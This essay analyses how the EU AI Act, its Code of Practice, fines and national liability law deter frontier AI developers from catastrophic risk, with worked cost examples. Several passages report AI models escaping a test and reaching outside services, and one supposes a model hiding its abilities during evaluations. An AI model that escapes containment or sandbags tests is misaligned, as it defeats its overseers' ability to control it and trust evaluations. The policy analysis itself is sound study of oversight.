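Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, gives developers four duties. A developer must evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must protect the model and the machines it runs on against intruders.

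A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act's duties therefore apply to payable, bankrupting and terminal catastrophes.

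The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. The details are in a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which includes a safety chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). A developer that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

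A developer that signs the Code of Practice first writes a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers, states which safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance. Before release, it must identify and analyse the model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It must send the AI Office a report on the assessment before the model goes on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

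Near misses matter much more under the Code than in a claim for damages. A near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable can oblige a developer to review its whole framework, even if the incident involved another company's similar model. Developers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. OpenAI took thirty days to tell the Australian government about the intrusion into its website.

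In the running example, skipping the €100 million testing programme would be a fairly clear breach, because the tests exist and work. It is less clear whether skipping the €2 billion delay would be one. Under the Code, developers should generally use at least state-of-the-art methods, which cannot reveal the danger in that version of the example. However, they should also leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests. A developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous therefore has more reason to wait under the Code than under fault law, although it chooses the margin itself.

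### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell asked when society should make firms pay for the harm they cause and when it should regulate their conduct in advance. He thought that differences in what firms and regulators know about the risk, and the costs of running each system, usually favour liability, while the chance that a firm couldn't pay for the harm or would escape a lawsuit favours regulation.

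Developers know more than officials about their own models, which is one of Weil's arguments against detailed safety rules. But this advantage is smaller than in most industries, because developers don't know how dangerous their models are either. The AI Office can also see test results from several competing companies, which none of those companies can. The Code makes some use of developers' knowledge by letting each write its own framework, but a developer in a hurry can write a lenient one.

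Better knowledge of a risk helps only if the firm has a reason to act on it. The developer in the example may understand the risk perfectly and still refuse to delay, because nine-tenths of the loss would fall on other people.

The developer's limited ability to pay strongly favours regulation. The catastrophe would cost €5,000 billion, and the developer has only €500 billion. A regulator can order a precaution even if the developer could not pay for the disaster that the precaution prevents.

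Nobody can sue after a terminal catastrophe, and few people could sue over a damaged election or a general loss of trust in banks. The AI Office needs no claimant to enforce the AI Act's duties, but a developer can still escape enforcement if officials never discover that it skipped a test.

**Running costs.** Unlike a regulator, which costs money every year, courts cost money only when somebody sues. This difference hardly matters for catastrophes. The Code's drafters assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would have these duties. If 15 companies each spent €50 million a year on compliance, and the AI Office employed 160 people at €200,000 each, the total would be €782 million a year. In the example, one precaution by one developer is worth €5 billion a year to society. The cost argument for liability is much stronger for ordinary accidents, because an official who inspected every hospital's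 drug pumps would mostly find nothing wrong.

Shavell concluded that society should often use both regulation and liability. A regulator sets a minimum standard that makes sense for nearly every firm, and liability gives unusually dangerous firms a reason to do more. For frontier AI, that incentive weakens as potential losses rise above the developer's assets.

### What a breach could cost

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The same ceiling applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access to its model. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for these, but the text of the article does not contain one.)

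Suppose the developer in the running example has a turnover of €50 billion, so the largest possible fine is €1.5 billion. If skipping a precaution carries a 30% chance of that fine each year, the expected fine is €450 million a year. Either precaution would also save the developer €500 million a year in expected damages if every valid claim succeeded. The two incentives are almost the same size, and each is enough to justify testing.

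The fines and the damages would probably feel very different to the people running the company. Over ten years, a developer that always skipped the precaution would have a 97% chance of at least one fine and about a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe. A manager could reasonably expect to have left before any claim for damages arrived.

The fine also does not depend on how dangerous the developer thinks its model is. If its managers believed the risk was a tenth of its true level, they would value the avoided damages at €50 million and skip the tests under liability alone, but the expected fine would still be €450 million.

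The comparison changes with the kind of company, as the table shows for four invented developers.

| Developer | Largest fine | Expected fine at a 30% chance | Yearly damages avoided by either precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: €1 billion in assets, €200 million turnover | €15 million | €4.5 million | €1 million |
| Fast-growing company: €130 billion in assets, €10 billion turnover last year | €300 million | €90 million | €130 million |
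| Running example: €500 billion in assets, €50 billion turnover | €1.5 billion | €450 million | €500 million |
| Large technology group: €400 billion in assets, €300 billion turnover | €9 billion | €2.7 billion | €400 million |

Neither incentive would make the start-up pay for €100 million of tests. The fast-growing company's maximum fine is low because it depends on last year's turnover, which is odd in an industry where revenue can multiply within a year. Only the large group would find the €2 billion delay worthwhile, because its fine is also based on income unrelated to AI.

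These are optimistic figures for deterrence. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. If its fines were typically a tenth of the maximum, the developer in the running example would expect to pay only €45 million a year and would skip the tests unless it also feared claims for damages.

To secure the delay, the Commission has a stronger tool than fines, because it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Suppose the developer earns €5 billion of its yearly profit in Europe and faces a 30% chance of losing a year's sales there if it refuses to delay. Its expected loss is €1.5 billion, or €1.95 billion with the expected fine, which is just short of the cost of the delay. The €500 million in expected damages raises the total to €2.45 billion, more than the delay would cost, so the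 developer would wait.

Such an order would only partly protect Europeans. The developer could still run the same model in California, and if the model escaped from a computer there, it could reach a European power grid.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Commission may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Those powers include demanding documents, evaluating a model directly and requiring a developer to reduce a risk. Christoph points out that evaluators can ask for source code, and that the Commission can make a developer's promises legally binding instead of fining it.

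The unit with the new powers had only 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 by 2030. The unit had roughly one person for each company that received its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

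Those requests covered security, external testing and monitoring after release. OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, Stanciuc writes that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January.

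In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code for programmers. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This is a problem for the argument that duties before harm work better than liability after it, since a regulator that doesn't hear about near misses loses much of its advantage over a court.

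The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after the proceedings began. At that pace, a 30% yearly chance of the maximum fine looks far too high for now. But Christoph thinks platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating, well before it fined any of them.

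### The research exemption

Whether the Commission can fine anyone for this summer's incidents depends on the exemption in Article 2(8) for research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites his view that the law's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. The Act's exemption for development and testing doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this helps the Commission only a little. The Act defines such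 testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended to try the models out on Hugging Face.

The Commission has given two accounts of its position. It told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An anonymous official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official's version would give the Act the same weakness as liability, because a careless developer that was lucky would never be held responsible for its carelessness.

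The text of the Act gives the broader version decent support. Article 55 requires developers to address risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would add little if the duties began only at release. According to Stanciuc, some of Bloomberg's sources take a similar approach and think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the duty applies only to something that meets the definition of a general-purpose model, and that definition contains the exclusion. The most natural compromise is that a developer planning to sell a model in Europe must manage the risks of its development, and that the Commission can penalise it once the model is on sale if it failed to do so.

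That reading would not cover a model the developer never sells. According to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, also took part. If it was already on sale in Europe at the time, the exemption for work before release would not cover OpenAI's use of it.

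Andrš argues that the Act may cover even unreleased models, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives four arguments for this conclusion and the objections to them. These arguments concern internal deployment, in which a company uses a model for its own work, such as writing code or doing AI research. The Act normally treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and then sells that system or puts it into service. The Act makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception does not cover systemic-risk models.

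Under the AI Act, a company that uses its own system puts it into service only if the use is in the EU. A developer that uses its most dangerous model only in California can therefore argue that it has done nothing the Act regulates. If that is right, the expected fine for careless work on such a model is zero rather than €450 million.

The duty to report incidents is also uncertain. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

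### Suing over a failed test

National fault law has no research exemption. Anyone who creates a danger has to take reasonable care to keep it from harming others, whether or not they are selling anything. If a model escaped from a test in California and damaged a company in Lyon, a French court would normally apply French law and ask whether the developer had isolated the test properly.

French law might not require fault. Since the *Jand'heur* case of 1930, a person has been strictly liable for damage done by a thing in their custody. It is unsettled whether a model, which has no physical form, counts as a thing. The developer would also argue that it had lost custody, relying on a 1941 ruling that a car's owner was not liable for an accident after the car was stolen. The comparison is imperfect because the model was not stolen and the developer may still have been running it on its own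 machines.

The PLD is much less likely to help, because it has a defence for products that the manufacturer never put on the market or into service. In *Veedfald*, a 2001 case about a Danish hospital, the EU's Court of Justice held that the similar defence in the 1985 directive mainly covers products that someone other than the producer removed from the manufacturing process, but also covers uses contrary to the producer's intention. An escape from a test fits the second category rather well.

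Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, raised an objection with Soares, asking whether it should be enough for a developer to say that it did not want the escape, or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it. If courts took the second approach, the defence would become a test of fault.

Both systems are therefore weakest against harm during testing. The AI Act may not apply, the PLD probably doesn't, and fault law applies but provides only compensation. For the typical break-in considered earlier, expected damages were €16,400 a year.

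### Centrepiece or gap-filler

American scholars disagreed about whether to rely on liability or regulation before the AI Act's duties took effect. In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law, the common-law name for civil liability, should play a supporting role. By Weil's account, they saw it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduced proper regulation. Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code as a vice-chair.

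They doubted that liability could deal with very large harms, and worried that courts would adapt too slowly and that irrational developers would carry on despite the threat of liability. They also feared that strict liability would hold back useful innovation. They took as their model the regulation of American nuclear power, which combines safety rules with compulsory insurance and a cap on liability.

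Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece because it deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers do not pay for the risks they impose on others. He argued that legislators could set the liability rules in advance instead of waiting for courts, that compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious decision-maker, and that regulators will make some rules too strict and others too lax. He thought the clearly worthwhile rules would mostly require things developers would do anyway if they expected to pay for the harm.

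He rejected the nuclear comparison because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. No set of rules short of a ban could therefore guarantee safety. In his view, a cap on liability would remove the developer's reason to look for better ways to make the system safe.

This criticism applies to the EU's Code. A company can evaluate a model by the best existing methods, report the results on time and still release a model that causes a catastrophe. Because the Code relies on the state of the art, it does more to make lagging companies catch up than to make leading ones improve.

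But Weil's case depends on punitive damages for near misses, which most European courts cannot award. Unless the law on damages changes, his analysis implies that Europe should rely mainly on regulation to address the largest risks. If liability is only compensatory, the example of the delay also contradicts his claim that liable developers would adopt worthwhile precautions anyway.

Weil concedes that liability leaves other gaps. A company may be unable to defend its models against a foreign state's hackers however much it fears lawsuits, so he accepts that some direct security rules may be necessary. Article 55 now provides such rules. He also describes a scenario in which Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI rushes out something harmful to stay ahead. No court would hold Meta liable for that harm, and the AI Act does not clearly deal with this kind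 of risk either.

The opposing view also has a weakness in Europe. If liability should fill the gaps until proper regulation arrives, the need for it depends on whether the AI Act, with 36 officials and a disputed exemption, counts as proper regulation. According to Soares, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute has written that information requests are a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act".

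### The dispute over reviving the AILD

On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether the EU needs new AI liability rules in addition to the AI Act. Socialists and Greens wanted them. Kim van Sparrentak asked why AI companies should be treated more leniently than the maker of an exploding phone charger. According to Stanciuc, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had helped lead Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. She accused the other side of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones.

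Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela blamed reluctant national governments for the AILD's withdrawal. He also said that the AI Act and the PLD already cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

The split did not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German conservative, called for liability requirements, mandatory testing before release, and international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Uuk said in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that Voss had also criticised the Commission for enforcing the AI Act too weakly.

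Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, argued against relying on it alone because a fine can punish a developer without compensating the victim. If the pump agent killed a patient in Lyon and the Commission fined its developer €1.5 billion, the patient's family would still have to prove its own case to receive any money.

Kokalari's position is stronger as an argument about deterrence. In the earlier illustration, the AILD's presumptions raised the share of valid claims that succeed from 50% to 70%, which made each precaution worth another €100 million a year to the developer. That is less than a quarter of the €450 million expected fine. Even if the chance of the maximum fine were only 7% a year, the AI Act would encourage either precaution slightly more than the AILD would.

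That comparison holds only for models the Act covers. For a model that leaves the laboratory only by escaping, the expected fine may be zero, in which case even a modest improvement in claimants' chances would add some deterrence. The AILD's presumption of causation might have helped in such cases, because it was not limited to products on the market. Van Sparrentak's proposal for a liability act that expressly covers testing and development would go further. Its effect on developers would still depend on whether it allowed courts to award more than the small losses escapes have caused so far.

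## Whether complying with the AI Act shields a developer from claims

If the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, as Kokalari told Parliament, a developer that follows it might expect some legal protection, called a safe harbour, when its model causes harm anyway. Under a formal safe harbour, a developer wins the case by proving it complied, and the judge does not consider whether it should have done more. Under a practical one, the judge can consider this but usually treats compliance as enough care. EU law gives developers no general formal safe harbour, but they may well have a practical one against claims based on fault.

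### No general immunity in EU law

No provision of the AI Act bars claims against a developer that complied with it. Under Recital 9, people harmed by AI systems keep their existing rights to compensation, including those under product liability law.

EU legislators write formal safe harbours when they want them. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for its users does not owe damages for illegal content it didn't know about. According to the Council of the European Union's 2024 draft, the AILD would have left that exemption unchanged. A frontier developer can probably make little use of it, because it covers what users upload, while a model's answers come from the developer's own system.

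Signing the Code of Practice gives less protection than some commentators have suggested. According to the European Commission's text, adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply, but Article 55 of the Act gives that presumption to companies that follow a harmonised European standard. Even for those companies, the presumption concerns the duties in the Act and would not oblige a court to reject a claim for damages.

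The AILD would have come closest to rewarding compliance in court, because its presumption of causation would not have applied to providers of high-risk systems who met the listed AI Act duties. Since the directive was withdrawn, no claimant gets that presumption, and complying gives providers no advantage in this respect.

### How German, French and Dutch courts treat compliance

In 2004 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a claim over an injury on a swimming pool's water slide. It said that technical standards generally don't list everything a careful person must do, but that judges can usually use them to work out what the duty of care requires. A standard is therefore a minimum, and judges are likely to look at it first. German courts take a similar view of public safety rules and official approvals. A manufacturer that knows of a danger the rules don't address must still act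 on it.

The French case closest to the problem of frontier AI concerns Distilbène, a synthetic hormone that UCB Pharma sold and doctors prescribed to pregnant women. Some of those women's daughters later developed cancer. French authorities had authorised the drug, but scientists had published warnings about it. In 2006 the Cour de cassation upheld rulings against UCB Pharma. The company should have acted even though the studies disagreed, and by taking no measures it had failed in its duty of vigilance. A developer facing mixed evidence about its model could be in the same position.

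France also has a written rule for strict liability, Article 1245-9 of the Civil Code, under which a producer can be liable for a defect even if it followed existing standards or held an official authorisation.

In the leading Dutch case, from 1972, a landowner had a permit to dump household waste, and the waste attracted birds that damaged a neighbour's fruit. The Dutch Supreme Court held that a permit does not in itself protect its holder from liability. A permit's effect on liability depends on the kind of permit, the interests behind the rules and the circumstances. A safety framework that no official has approved would probably protect a developer less than a permit would.

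None of these cases involved AI, but courts in all three countries would probably treat the AI Act's requirements as a minimum standard of care. In Germany and the Netherlands, breaching a statute meant to protect the claimant can itself make the defendant liable, while compliance is only evidence of care. Caron and Bonneville, in *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, expect French judges to treat both compliance and non-compliance with the AI Act as evidence when they assess fault.

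### Defects that the law itself causes

The same imbalance exists under the PLD. In the European Union's consolidated text, a product is defective if it lacks either the safety that people are entitled to expect or the safety that the law requires. A model can therefore meet every legal requirement and still be defective. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption of defect, but compliance is only one of the circumstances a court considers and creates no presumption of safety.

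Article 11 contains one formal defence based on compliance. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the product's compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. This defence is very narrow because, under Recital 49 in the text the Council of the European Union published, compliance must have been "precisely the reason" for the defect.

Suppose a law required every drug-pump agent to send doses without decimal points, and a pump therefore read 1.5 as 15. The developer could use the defence, because it could not have obeyed the law without creating the defect. If the law only required the agent to be accurate, the defence would fail, because the law did not require an inaccurate agent.

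Most of a frontier developer's duties resemble the accuracy rule. Article 55 lets the developer choose the design, and the Code is voluntary. The defence might help if the Commission ordered a specific change to a model and that change caused the harm. Even then, the developer would have to show that it had no safer way to comply with the order.

### Why compliance may still protect a developer

A judge deciding whether a developer tested its model properly must assess work that few people outside the industry understand. Caron and Bonneville warn that documenting this work for non-specialist judges is slow and expensive. The court can appoint an expert, but the expert also needs a standard to compare the developer's conduct with.

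The Code is the obvious standard to use because it is public and detailed, independent experts drafted it, and most of the leading developers have signed it. CSET judged in July 2025 that its safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was then doing. A claimant who argues that following the Code was not enough has to explain what would have been, and may need a witness from a rival laboratory to do so.

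A compliant developer also has better records. The Code requires it to keep descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and to keep track of its key decisions. It can use these records in court to explain why each choice looked reasonable at the time. The claimant starts with much less information, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and risk reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

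The file can also help the claimant. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arose before the disaster and the developer did nothing, the claimant would have unusually good evidence of carelessness. A claimant with a plausible case under the PLD could ask the court to order the developer to disclose the report. The records therefore protect a developer much better if it acts on the warnings in them.

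### A signatory that followed its own framework

Suppose a developer has signed the Code. Under the developer's safety framework, the risk of attacks on infrastructure is acceptable if the model breaks into a simulated power grid in fewer than 1% of attempts. In tests, the model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. The managers approve the release, and criminals use the model to cause the blackout across central Europe.

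Nobody outside the company has to approve its framework, though the framework may look official in court. Under the Code, a framework is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, but it doesn't have to wait for a response. It also sets its own limit for acceptable risk, though it must justify the choice. CSET sees some value in companies setting their own limits in advance, because they then cannot quietly adjust them before a launch.

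A factory owner who lost production would have to sue under national fault law. The developer would point to the Code, the framework, the test results and the lack of any objection from the AI Office, and a judge with no other benchmark might accept that as sufficient care.

The factory's best answer is that the 1% limit was itself careless, however faithfully the developer followed it. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, criminals who let the model try 1,000 times have a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once. A judge can understand this without knowing how the model works. A French court might also see a resemblance to UCB Pharma, since the developer had measured the danger and taken no further precautions. The practical safe harbour would probably fail in this case.

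The developer's defence would be more likely to hold if the model had hidden its abilities during the tests. The factory would then have to name a better test that a careful developer would have used. If no such test existed, the developer would probably win under fault law with or without the Code.

A resident who fell seriously ill in an unheated flat could sue under the PLD instead. The court would then ask whether the model was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and compliance would help the developer much less. The development-risk defence would fail because the developer's own tests had revealed the weakness. The practical safe harbour therefore matters most for claims outside the PLD, such as business losses and harm from models that escape during internal tests.

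### The effect on extra care

If courts always accept compliance with the AI Act as sufficient care, a developer thinking only of damages will comply and stop there.

Suppose the developer in the running example already does the €100 million tests, leaving a 0.1% yearly chance of the €5,000 billion catastrophe. A second check, beyond what the Code requires, would cost €60 million a year and halve that chance, cutting society's expected losses by €2.5 billion a year. The developer can lose only its €500 billion in assets, so the check could save it at most €250 million a year in expected damages.

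It saves that much only if a court would find the developer careless for skipping the check. The table assumes that the claimants can prove everything else.

| Chance that a court accepts compliance as enough | Yearly value of the second check to the developer |
|---|---|
| 0% | €250 million |
| 50% | €125 million |
| 76% | €60 million |
| 90% | €25 million |
| 100%, as under a formal safe harbour | €0 |

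The developer would pay for the check as long as courts accepted compliance as a defence less than 76% of the time. A safe harbour that exists only in practice and sometimes fails can therefore keep a useful incentive, while a formal one removes it.

A safe harbour also gives a developer another reason to run the €100 million tests, because it loses its protection if it skips them. If the Code clearly required the second check as well, the developer would have the same reason to pay for that. A safe harbour therefore encourages developers to meet the Act's standard but gives them no reason in liability law to exceed it, so its effect on deterrence depends on how demanding that standard is.

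### Whether the standard keeps moving

Defenders of the Code can reply that its standard will rise without new legislation, because its wording is open-ended. Signatories must often use at least the "state of the art", which the Code's glossary places at the forefront of research and beyond the best practice developers already accept. They must also keep their frameworks up to date and review them at least once a year after a model's release. If a rival published the second check in March and it clearly worked, a signatory that still ignored it at its next review would struggle to show it had complied.

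This is a good reply for testing methods, but somebody still has to invent the better test. A developer that invents one raises the standard for itself as well as for its rivals, so it has a reason not to look for expensive tests. It might still publish one if its rivals would find the test harder to run than it does.

The reply is weaker on how much risk is acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Two signatories could choose limits that differ by a factor of ten, and each could give a justification that the AI Office didn't challenge. Developers can learn more about the danger from better tests, but test results can't establish how much danger is acceptable.

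Open-ended wording also makes the safe harbour less reliable, because the judge has to decide what the state of the art was on the day of release. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that uncertainty about a legal standard can make firms take too much care or too little. Firms are likely to take too much when a little extra care greatly reduces their chance of losing in court. If a developer could pay for only a tenth of the harm, the greater danger seems to be that it would take too little care.

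### Immunity in exchange for certification

Some American proposals would turn the practical safe harbour into a formal one. Ball (2025) suggests in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a government commission should license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could opt in by choosing one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm that others caused by misusing its model.

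A developer would lose the protection by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the protection would not cover a model that escaped from the developer's own tests. If a private body overlooked violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball hopes this would stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

Ball argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody can sue a phone company over a fraud committed on its lines. He also argues that without a safe harbour, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards, in whichever case came first. The first argument is weaker, because a phone line gives a fraudster no expertise, whereas a model might supply most of the skill behind an attack on a power grid, and its developer can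 train it to refuse. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with liability protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, which suggests that immunity should come with strict regulation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill also called SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for certain disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model, and it must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the legal basis for the Code. Signing the Code could therefore have helped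 a developer gain immunity in Illinois, although it doesn't provide that immunity in Europe.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior said the bill's authors were "setting the bar very low", and Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible".

The threshold could also have let a developer owe less for causing more deaths. At €200,000 a death, a developer whose agent killed 99 people might owe €19.8 million, while one whose agent killed 100 might owe nothing. By contrast, strict liability begins at a similar threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. Ball mentions a softer version of his plan that also avoids this problem. The immunity would end above a limit such as $500 million of property damage, or become a presumption of reasonable care that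 claimants could rebut.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. On 6 July the governor signed a different law, which requires audits and incident reporting from developers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

Ball's exchange could work better than ordinary liability if the liability it replaced was strong. Suppose misuse would cause the catastrophe in the running example, and the developer would be strictly liable for it. After running the €100 million tests, the developer would still expect to pay €500 million a year in damages, so it would accept further requirements costing up to that amount in return for immunity. A certifier could insist on the €60 million second check, but not on the €2 billion delay.

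Offering immunity in exchange for the second check works much less well under European fault law. If courts already accepted compliance with the Code 90% of the time, skipping the check would cost the developer only €25 million a year in expected damages, so it would not spend €60 million on the check to obtain immunity.

Immunity from strict liability under the PLD would be worth more to a developer, but national parliaments cannot grant it. Article 3 of the PLD forbids more lenient national rules except where the directive allows them, so the EU would have to amend the directive first.

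## How firms in other industries responded to remote liability

The calculations so far assume that a developer weighs the cost of each precaution against the damages it would save, however unlikely or distant those damages are. In the running example, the €100 million testing programme saves the developer at most €500 million a year, so managers who gave remote losses less than a fifth of their proper weight would reject even that programme.

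Economists have studied what happened in manufacturing, oil drilling and banking when the law changed what firms or their managers might have to pay. The firms usually responded, but some did so by arranging for someone else to owe the money.

### Handing dangerous work to small firms

In 1973 the American company Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone and gave the work to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two of its former employees. Kepone dust soon covered the floor of the new plant, and both companies were discharging the chemical illegally into Virginia's James River. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), Life Sciences never paid its $3.8 million fine because it was worth $32 by then. A federal court still fined Allied $13.2 million in 1976, though a company in its position might have avoided a fine if its own discharges had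 been legal.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined whether firms commonly used small corporations to avoid liability. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, where disease can appear decades after exposure, giving a firm time to put its assets out of claimants' reach. They ran regressions on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability in the early 1970s to faster entry in the riskier sectors. They estimated that the desire to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the country by roughly 20%.

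The study's design can't fully support such a large effect. The study counted new firms but did not observe large companies handing over hazardous work. Federal workplace-safety regulation also began in the early 1970s and was in some respects lighter for small employers, so a company could have had regulatory reasons to move dangerous jobs to a small contractor.

Alberini and Austin had a better source of variation, because American states set their own laws on who pays to clean up contaminated sites. Strict liability applied to polluters in 27 states in 1987 and in 40 by 1995, while the other states required proof of negligence or had no cleanup liability programme. The two economists compared the number of people injured in chemical spills across states and years.

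Strict liability appeared to cut injuries from spills by about half once Alberini and Austin accounted for the fact that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it. Without that adjustment, a state with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as a comparable state with a negligence rule, and allowing for fixed differences between states reduced the gap only to about 40%. Another of their estimates implies a slower improvement, of about 10% over five years. The version they published in 2002 also concludes that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe.

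A result whose sign depends on the statistical model is fairly weak evidence. The model predicts which states adopted strict liability partly from their past spills, but past spills may also predict future injuries for reasons unrelated to liability, such as a state having old chemical plants.

The findings on plant size suggest that firms were avoiding liability as well as taking more care. In strict-liability states, a 1% increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of large plants had no clear association with injuries. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of large plants instead. One would expect this pattern if large firms had passed their riskiest work to small ones under strict liability. However, the study had no data on assets, so it defined small plants as those with fewer than 20 employees, even though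 such plants could belong to rich companies.

### When the law protected parent companies

The American Superfund law lets the government make polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites, sometimes decades after the pollution. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, and claims against some companies have exceeded $1 billion. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt, the government may try to recover the money from its parent company.

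In 1998 the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company is liable as the operator of a subsidiary's site only if the parent itself ran the site. Courts in some regions had already used a similarly narrow rule. Courts in other regions had held parents liable merely for being able to control the subsidiary, so the ruling made it harder to hold parents liable only in those regions.

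Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, and they could compare plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals. Where the ruling gave parents new protection, subsidiaries' toxic emissions to the ground rose by 5% to 9% over the next five years. Plants there made 15% to 17% fewer production process changes aimed at reducing pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were polluting more while producing about the same amount.

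This is good evidence that firms respond to remote liability. The plants changed what they did even though a cleanup might be many years away and the parent company would pay only if the subsidiary could not. Investors also bid up shares in the most exposed parent companies by about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing.

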